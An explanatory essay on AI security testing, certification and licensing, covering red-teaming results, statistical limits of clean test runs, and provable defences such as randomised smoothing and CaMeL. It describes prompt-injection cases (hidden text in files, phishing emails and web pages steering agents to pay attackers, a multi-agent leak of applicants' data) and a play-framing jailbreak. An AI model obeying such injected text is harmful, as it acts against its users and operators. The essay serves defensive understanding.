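# Can voluntary security testing of AI systems give verifiable assurance? Testing compared with certification and licensing

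## What security testing, certification and licensing each claim

Security testing of an AI system means attacking or checking it, with its owner's permission, to find out how someone could mislead it or break into it. Most of this testing is voluntary, so developers and the organisations that use their systems decide what to test and what to do about the results. Certification and licensing are older practices, also used for electrical goods and radio equipment, that add a formal decision to the checking. A certificate is an independent body's statement that a product, process or organisation meets a written standard. A licence is an authority's permission, which is required to begin or continue an activity.

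Security testing, certification and licensing are all meant to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Assurance is verifiable if someone other than the developer can check the evidence. A test report, a certificate and a licence for the same AI system can make quite different claims about it.

### The parts of an AI system and their weaknesses

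A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training on data has adjusted until the model gives useful output. An AI agent is a system that can act as well as answer, for instance by sending email or running code. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of an industry body for large AI developers, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the "harness" of software around it, the computing environment where it runs, and the outside tools it can call on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts the data and the processes of training, testing and deployment. The system usually also includes a "system prompt", instructions that the developer or application designer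 places ahead of whatever the user types to set out the model's task and limits.

A model receives those instructions, the user's question and any document it reads as one run of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into material that the system will read, and the system acts on them against its user or operator. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless case in which two AI assistants were asked for worked answers to an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also held a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts, and both assistants solved it. Criminals use the same technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found scam emails written to manipulate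 AI assistants as well as their human readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the company Zscaler, whose hidden text is meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, a model that refuses to write malicious code might comply when the user presents the same request as a scene in a play.

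Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who adds altered pictures to the training data can make an image classifier give a chosen label to anything with a small white square on it. According to NIST, poisoning about 0.001% of the training set can be enough. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. It therefore tells them to record where and when they obtained public data, so that they can trace any later report of poisoning.

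A model's weights are worth stealing because an intruder who copies them from a developer's server can run the model out of the developer's sight and strip out its refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host a model with published weights themselves can also get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts.

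The last group is ordinary software flaws, which can also occur in systems without AI. A chatbot's web server might show one customer another customer's conversations because a programmer forgot to check who was requesting them.

### Find, fix and retest

Scanning, red teaming and hardening are steps in one cycle. Vulnerability scanning runs a prepared set of automated checks or attacks against a system to look for known kinds of weakness. Red teaming authorises skilled people or programs to attack the system and lets them devise their own attacks. Hardening changes the system so that attacks fail or do less harm, and then the testers attack again. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how red teaming, vulnerability management, incident detection and threat intelligence at Google all feed into "remediation", which means fixing the problems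 they uncover.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, illustrates the first two steps. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in them. It first tried 31 publicly known attacks, picking the best for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, so its attack success rate against these known attacks, meaning the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, was zero. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. With this program, GLM-5.2 appeared to take more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models CAISI evaluated, but fewer than the closed US models.

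Human red teams can look for new kinds of harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, distinguishes red teaming from running a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already thought of. For example, because the newest models may be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team considered how someone might use them maliciously.

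Flaws in AI systems are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty line of code. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which shifts the effort towards limiting the damage. Meserole gives an example of such a limit. An agent is at particular risk of leaking private data if it can read that data, reads untrusted material, and can send messages out. Removing one of these abilities reduces the risk even if the model remains easy to fool, but it also makes the agent less useful.

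Retesting requires new attacks as well as old ones. CAISI found that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than the earlier version against the hijacking attacks from previous tests. When red teamers wrote attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the success rate rose dramatically. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) concludes that red teaming must be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application. ETSI also advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

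### Security tests and capability tests

Security tests measure how vulnerable an AI system is to attack, while capability tests measure what the system could do to other people. Public debate often conflates the two, partly because the same institutes carry out both and partly because "AI security" can refer to either. Meserole's testimony covers both under that heading and spends more time on how well models can hack than on how well anyone can protect them. NIST's list of CAISI's duties has separate items for the capabilities of AI systems and potential security vulnerabilities.

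The GLM-5.2 assessment has separate sections for capability and agent security. To measure capability, CAISI gave models real flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser and measured how far they could turn those flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible targets, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. A high score on this test means the model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. For agent security, CAISI counted successful hijackings, so a high score means the product is more vulnerable. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. It switched the safeguards on for the security tests, to match what the public gets.

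Some tests measure only what a model can do, or only how well it resists attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined what a Chinese model could do in cyber operations. A buyer can't infer from that result whether a stranger's email could hijack Kimi K3. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models (general-purpose models near the current limit of capability). Participants hijacked every model at least once, some far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

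Safeguard tests don't fit neatly into either kind. They measure whether a user can get past the model's refusals, which is a security question, but the harm would fall on someone outside. Their results also depend on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak added. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks but had no openly malicious wording, and it refused none of them.

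### Who checks, and what they issue

AI developers have only partly adopted the settled vocabulary that engineers and trade officials use for testing, certification and licensing. The NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) begins by distinguishing three kinds of checker. The first party is the organisation that supplies the product, the second party has an interest in using it, as a customer does, and a third party is independent of both.

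They also distinguish testing a product from vouching for it. A test determines some characteristic of the product by a set procedure. Someone must then review the evidence and state that the product meets the requirements. That statement is called a supplier's declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent body does. A red-team report records what the testers tried and what they found, so in this vocabulary it is neither. A developer can hire an outside laboratory and use its results to support a declaration, but the developer still issues the declaration.

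| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What comes out | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The developer | The developer, or testers it hires | A test report, often private | The developer chooses whether to fix, delay or release |
| Customer's test | The customer | The customer, or testers it hires | Evidence for a decision to buy or deploy | The customer asks for changes or goes elsewhere |
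| Supplier's declaration | Usually a standards body or regulator | The supplier, sometimes with outside laboratories | The supplier's written statement | Penalties or removal from the market, where the law provides for them |
| Third-party audit | A standards body, regulator or contract | An independent body with access to non-public information | An audit report | Whatever the contract or law behind the audit lays down |
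| Certification | A standards body, regulator or owner of the scheme | An independent certifier | A certificate | No certificate, a demand for correction, or withdrawal |
| Accreditation | Mostly international standards bodies | An accreditation body | Recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent | The laboratory or certifier loses that recognition |
| Licensing | Legislators or a public authority | The authority, or bodies whose work it accepts | Permission | The activity may not start, or must stop |

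Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to test, but not whether a particular product passed. Accreditation bodies, which assess the laboratories, attest to their own compliance with the international standard for their work, although in many cases they also assess one another.

Product certification assesses the product itself, as under Common Criteria, the international scheme for security certification of IT products. Management-system certification assesses how an organisation runs itself. To certify a company under ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security, auditors examine its policies and whether staff follow them, but they need not test its chatbot for prompt injection. Some schemes also require surveillance, meaning repeated checks after the certificate is issued. US rules for radio transmitters, for instance, require certifiers to take samples from suppliers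 or the market and report their findings every year.

*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes licensing as mandatory certification before release. It considers it impractical to license every AI system because AI will be built into so many products. In comments to the agency, OpenAI and others supported licences for the most capable models. Opponents feared that licensing would protect large companies from new rivals. One also raised the security concern that developers who must wait for permission may have to wait before correcting an error in a product already in use.

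### Voluntary and compulsory checks

Both testing and certification can be voluntary or compulsory. Carnahan and Phelps give examples from ordinary trade. US rules require makers of children's products to have independent laboratories test them. ENERGY STAR, the label for efficient appliances, is voluntary and relies on independent certification. Radio transmitters must be certified. Most red teaming of AI is voluntary testing, as are the US government's tests of AI models under Executive Order 14409.

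Making a test compulsory does not in itself make it more thorough, and regulators seldom rely on testing alone. The rules for children's products work alongside fines, criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls. According to the primer, a supplier's own declaration is usually enough when a failure to conform would have minor consequences, or when there are suitable penalties or ways to remove the product from the market. A single AI standard can contain both requirements and recommendations. ETSI's document says developers "shall" test a model before release and operators "shall" test it before deployment, but that they "should" use independent testers. These provisions apply to companies that have adopted the standard or must follow it under a law or contract.

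### Three questions to put to any result

Accreditation and audits exist largely to check whether testers carried out a test as stated. For AI red teaming, even the description of the test may be vague, since *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the term is applied to a broad range of practices, some of them close to automated benchmarking. Repeating the test may not confirm that it was carried out as stated either. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attack success rate belongs to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, so they suggest a series of runs to get an approximate value.

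A test result may not hold for the system in use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that tests of the developer's online service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Results can differ even more when a company connects the model to its email and customer records. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises many current red-teaming exercises for concentrating on the model and neglecting the larger system around it.

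Passing a test may not mean less harm, because a standard can leave out the part that hurts people. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a safety standard for the cord gives no confidence in the heating element. An AI test can have the same gap if it uses the wrong attacks. For a bank's chatbot, Srivastava and colleagues say, the score is informative only if the attacks concern banking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a system might do well against research attacks and still lose customers' money to a simple one that the test left out.

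## How much a run of passed tests can prove

Even a well-chosen set of tests covers only a tiny share of the inputs an AI system will receive in use. If the system passes them all, it may have no flaws, or its flaws may appear too rarely for that number of tests to catch. Statistics can set an upper limit on the failure rate if the tests resemble a random sample of real use, but attackers make that condition hard to meet.

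### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a system would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. In this sense, 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

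After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the product 10 million times, that rate would mean 10,000 failures, though the real number may be far lower. Lowering the maximum rate to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and would still allow up to ten failures in 10 million uses. Whether ten is acceptable depends on whether a failure means a wrong opening time or a leaked medical record. A customer who hears that a chatbot passed 100% of its security tests needs to know how many tests there were.

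The rule assumes that each test is a separate random draw from the inputs the system will receive, and that the failure rate stays the same throughout. AI tests often break these assumptions. Testers who reword each of 30 attacks a hundred times have 3,000 tests, but if the rewordings of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, those tests are little more informative than 30 separate ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then nearer 10% than 0.1%. Tests from before a change to the model or its system prompt are not direct evidence about the new version, because the failure rate may have changed.

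Fixing a flaw also changes the system being tested. Suppose a chatbot fails its 2,000th test, the developer corrects the fault, and the chatbot passes the next 1,000 tests. Only those 1,000 tests are fresh evidence about the corrected version, and they put a ceiling of 0.3% on its failure rate. Rerunning the first 2,000 tests helps less, because the developer may have fixed the system for those inputs and few others.

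### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began using software to control aircraft and industrial plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

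Tracking how fast a program improves as developers remove its bugs can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to about 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

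Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because developers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving bugs that are harder to find and matter less in ordinary use. In data from a command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

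They also asked how well a failure-free run predicts future reliability. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after a failure-free time t₀, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can be 50% sure of another 1,000, but 95% sure of only about 53.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the software can conclude more, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. Such belief could come from the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at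 (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even this is generous, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The same difficulty limits how much a certificate for a company's development process can add to tests of its product.

Unlike builders of flight controls, AI developers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a second and a hundred copies of the model run side by side, 3 million tests take a little over eight hours. But a person or program must then judge 3 million answers. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible, which makes doubts about the test set-up and how it tells right answers from wrong ones more important. They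 also reject the fixed numerical limits that later writers had attributed to them. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence testers can collect about it.

If an automatic grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it can't detect some kind of failure at all, such as a leak of private data in coded form, no number of clean tests can establish an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

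### Attackers with many tries

Some faults almost never cause errors in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. That rarity protects against accidental failure, but much less against someone who is looking for the fault.

In the simplest model, an attacker makes k independent tries, each with the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 63%.

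| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

By the rule of three, the success rate per try could still be 3/n after n clean tests. At that rate, the formula gives an attacker who also makes n tries a 95% chance of getting through. A clean run therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many tries as the testers did, and attackers can automate their tries as easily as testers can. An operator can lower that chance without changing the model by blocking accounts after repeated suspicious requests, which reduces k.

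The formula still assumes that the attacker learns nothing. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts the attack after each refusal, so the chance of success can rise with every try. In an artificial example where that chance starts at one in a million and doubles each time, the probability that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is more than 70%, compared with about 0.002% if the chance stayed fixed. Nobody knows the real pattern of learning in advance, so testers can't simply put a better number into the formula.

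Adaptive attackers also undermine the ceiling, because it applies to an average over the inputs testers sampled. If one input in a billion reliably defeats a system, random testers will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who works it out or reads about it online needs only one try. Even if CAISI's 31 failed attacks on GLM-5.2 had been a random sample of everything attackers would try, the success rate could still have been about 9%. They were not a random sample, and CAISI's tailored attacks were more successful.

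Testers can still use the rule of three if they count attackers instead of inputs. If ten red teams of similar skill each spend two weeks adapting their attacks and all of them fail, each team counts as one clean test. With so few tests, the approximation 3/n is slightly too high, and the exact ceiling is 26%. So there could still be about a one in four chance that the next team of that kind will succeed. This ceiling applies to adaptive attackers, unlike one calculated from 3,000 fixed prompts, but ten expert teams are expensive and the ceiling doesn't cover a more skilled or better-funded team.

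### Estimating undiscovered flaws from overlap

When red teams do find flaws, their lists can give a clue to how many remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals. They mark and release some, then see what share of a second catch is marked. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) date the method's use for estimating the faults left after a software inspection to 1992.

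Suppose that one team finds 30 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 24, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 24 findings are 40% of the total, and the total is 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is

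N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the two teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. This estimate is quite sensitive to luck. If the teams' findings had overlapped by 10 flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 28 remaining flaws, and with an overlap of 15 it would be 9.

A more serious error arises if both teams use the same scanner. They will tend to find the same flaws, so their overlap might rise from 12 to 20 even though they haven't searched more thoroughly. The estimated total then falls to 36. Since the teams have found 34 different flaws, only two seem to remain. If the system really has 60 flaws, 26 are still there.

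Separate tools don't fully solve this, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate groups write to do the same job. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam warn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates of remaining faults come out too low. They propose correcting the estimates using experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a study of several versions of the method, recommends models in which some defects are easier to find than others. Its attempt to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections ran into theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

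The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks the chatbot's web server and the other works only on prompt injection, they may share no findings, and the formula then has no finite answer. The teams need the same target and scope but different people and methods.

When an AI model searches for vulnerabilities, a single run can miss flaws that a second run finds. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of its models twice. Of all the confirmed flaws a model found across its two runs, 35% to 83% appeared in both, depending on the model, and a single run found about 68% to 91% on average. A second run is therefore often worthwhile. But applying the overlap formula to the two runs estimates only how many flaws that model can find, because the model has the same blind spots both times.

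Another way to measure security testers' performance, described in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), is to plant vulnerabilities and see what proportion the testers find. If they find 16 of 20 planted flaws, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to find. Testers can also make an estimate by leaving one team's discoveries unfixed until a second team has searched. Both estimates apply only to code that isn't changing. If developers change the code quickly, they may add vulnerabilities faster than they fix them.

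For AI systems, it is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw. A hundred jailbreaks might exploit one weakness or a hundred, and the estimate depends on which. The method works best where a flaw has clear boundaries, such as a missing permission check in the software around the model. To check the result, an outsider needs both teams' original lists and some evidence that neither team saw the other's list before finishing its own.

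### When to stop an automated search

Companies that run automated tests on ordinary software have to decide when to stop. They usually use fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for errors. Unlike a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input, a fuzzer covers only the inputs it has tried.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting with a security company whose fuzzer was part of a certification scheme for medical devices. The scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. In this case the certificate, which ought to be more definite than a test report, depended on the same kind of judgement about when to stop testing.

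*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) again takes its remedy from ecology, treating inputs as individual animals and the program's different behaviours as species. If ecologists keep meeting species that they have seen only once, there are probably many more that they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour at about f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs the fuzzer has tried and f₁ is the number of behaviours it has seen exactly once. After a million inputs with 50 such behaviours, the chance is 0.005%. Most new behaviours are harmless, so if the fuzzer has found no error, the chance that the next input will expose one should be lower still.

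Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. The estimates describe only what this fuzzer would find if it kept running, and they cover only errors that the tool can detect. A standard tool can detect a memory error, for example, but a fuzzer might trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges and not register it as a failure.

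Another problem is that modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and build further inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this makes estimates of remaining risk substantially too low if they were designed for purely random testing. An engineer who trusts these estimates might stop the search when it needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

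More recent estimates still have large errors. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested several methods on eight real programs. With purely random testing, the Good-Turing estimate was too high because it counts each new piece of code separately, even when one input reaches hundreds of connected pieces. Their own method counts such a group once, which cut the testing time wasted before a decision to stop to about a seventh. With fuzzers that learn, one existing method underestimated the chance of a new discovery by a factor of at least a hundred on every program. Two others, including an adapted version of Lee and Böhme's, overestimated it by a factor of between ten and a hundred on average. An overestimate wastes money, but an underestimate could lead someone to release an unsafe product. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact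 of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, write that determining how much of a real program a fuzzer could ever reach, and therefore when to stop, is still an open problem. They set out experiments to check a proposed rule for when the estimates become reliable.

Programs that search for new jailbreaks or prompt injections often learn from failed attempts too, so their clean runs may be biased in the same way. They also have no ready-made species to count. A fuzzer can record which branches of a program's code an input reaches, but a language model runs much the same calculations whatever the input. Testers would first have to decide what counts as a new behaviour, and the estimate would depend on their choice.

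### Forecasting rare failures

Tests of a language model can provide evidence that a pass or fail result leaves out. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one that refuses a dangerous request once might answer it on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both end in refusal can have very different probabilities of eliciting a dangerous answer, and the one with the higher probability came closer to doing so.

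The method extrapolates from how these near misses get worse as the number of queries grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing harmful instructions, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has cut the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, so it forecasts a chance of about 10⁻⁴ for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 460 for the worst in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They expect this pattern because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods.

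The forecasting method was tested on Anthropic's models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging many answers. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word that would make them useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query's chance of success would exceed one half.

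These forecasts can also replace the single p in the repeated-attempts formula. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this probability can be high even when no single query is likely to work, because many small chances add up. A developer who checked only that each known jailbreak usually fails would miss that risk.

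A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a safety decision, and the forecast rests on only ten values, so it can change with the particular queries in the test. The experiments covered deployments up to a few thousand times larger than the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to extend that far but couldn't check it. More fundamentally, they assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and their simulated attackers don't adapt. They recognise that real attackers may adapt, and suggest updating the forecasts with the queries people send during deployment. To repeat the calculation, a regulator or customer would need the developer to provide the model's output probabilities or allow enough queries to estimate them.

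## What mathematical proof can and cannot certify about an AI system

Estimates based on tests hold only if the test inputs resemble those the system will receive later. A mathematical proof can cover every input of a defined kind, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers often call such a proof a certificate and the system "certified", but this is unrelated to certification by an independent body. Anyone with the skill can check a proof step by step, but it establishes only the exact statement proved, under its assumptions.

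### Randomised smoothing

Some of the best-known certificates for AI come from image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Stronger attacks later broke many of the defences researchers proposed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead proved a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier.

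The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the label that the classifier chooses most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the image by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

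The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, where a change of 1 spans the full range of brightness. An attacker limited to a size of 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

The proof works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. In the example, an alteration of size 0.3 could cut the winning share from 90% to 75% at worst. Only an alteration of at least 0.64 could cut it to half.

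Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Attackers can't tamper with this sample, because the certifier generates the noise. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three pA is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37 at σ = 0.5. More samples reduce the remaining chance of error.

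On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed stronger noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Each certificate covers only one image and those very close to it, so the calculation must be repeated for each new photograph.

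### From pixels to language

Small numerical changes are a poor model of hostile language. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", and an attacker can reword an entire request without changing its meaning. In a prompt injection, the attacker may add pages of new text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the bell-curve noise used for images is not well defined for words. Its method instead deletes random parts of the user's query and leaves the system prompt intact.

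*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes SmoothLLM as the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks. The defence scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each scrambled copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it 98.8% of the time.

The 80% is the hardest part to justify. The proof, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, concerns a harmful request followed by a string of characters that overcomes the model's refusal. It assumes that the string always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* relaxes this by allowing a small chance that the string still works. Either assumption may suit the gibberish that automated attacks often produce, but a harmful request presented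 as a scene in a play can still work after a few characters change. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general, including for models whose weights are secret, but none of these certificates covers everything a hostile person might write.

### Security by design

Another approach accepts that an attacker may fool the model and limits what a fooled model can do. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this for AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a short task: read the messages in a channel, find Bob's email address and send him a note about a meeting. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and decides what to do. CaMeL divides the work:

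1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns Bob's address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels the address with its source and with who may read it, and checks the developer's rules before each action.

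One of the messages might contain a hidden order to forward the user's files. The privileged model never receives that order, so the program has no forwarding step. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that only trusted instructions determine which steps the system can take, however persuasive the hidden text is.

The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL will then block the note only if the developer has written a rule against sending to addresses from untrusted sources. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such designs, identifies a gap in the labelling. If the program skips a step because of untrusted data, CaMeL doesn't label the values the step would have changed, even though skipping it reveals something about the data.

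The separation makes some tasks harder, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the material. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. The drop in completed tasks depends on the model and the setting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that on another benchmark CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

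They also found that the guarantee can fail when agents protected by CaMeL work together, even if it holds for each agent separately. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

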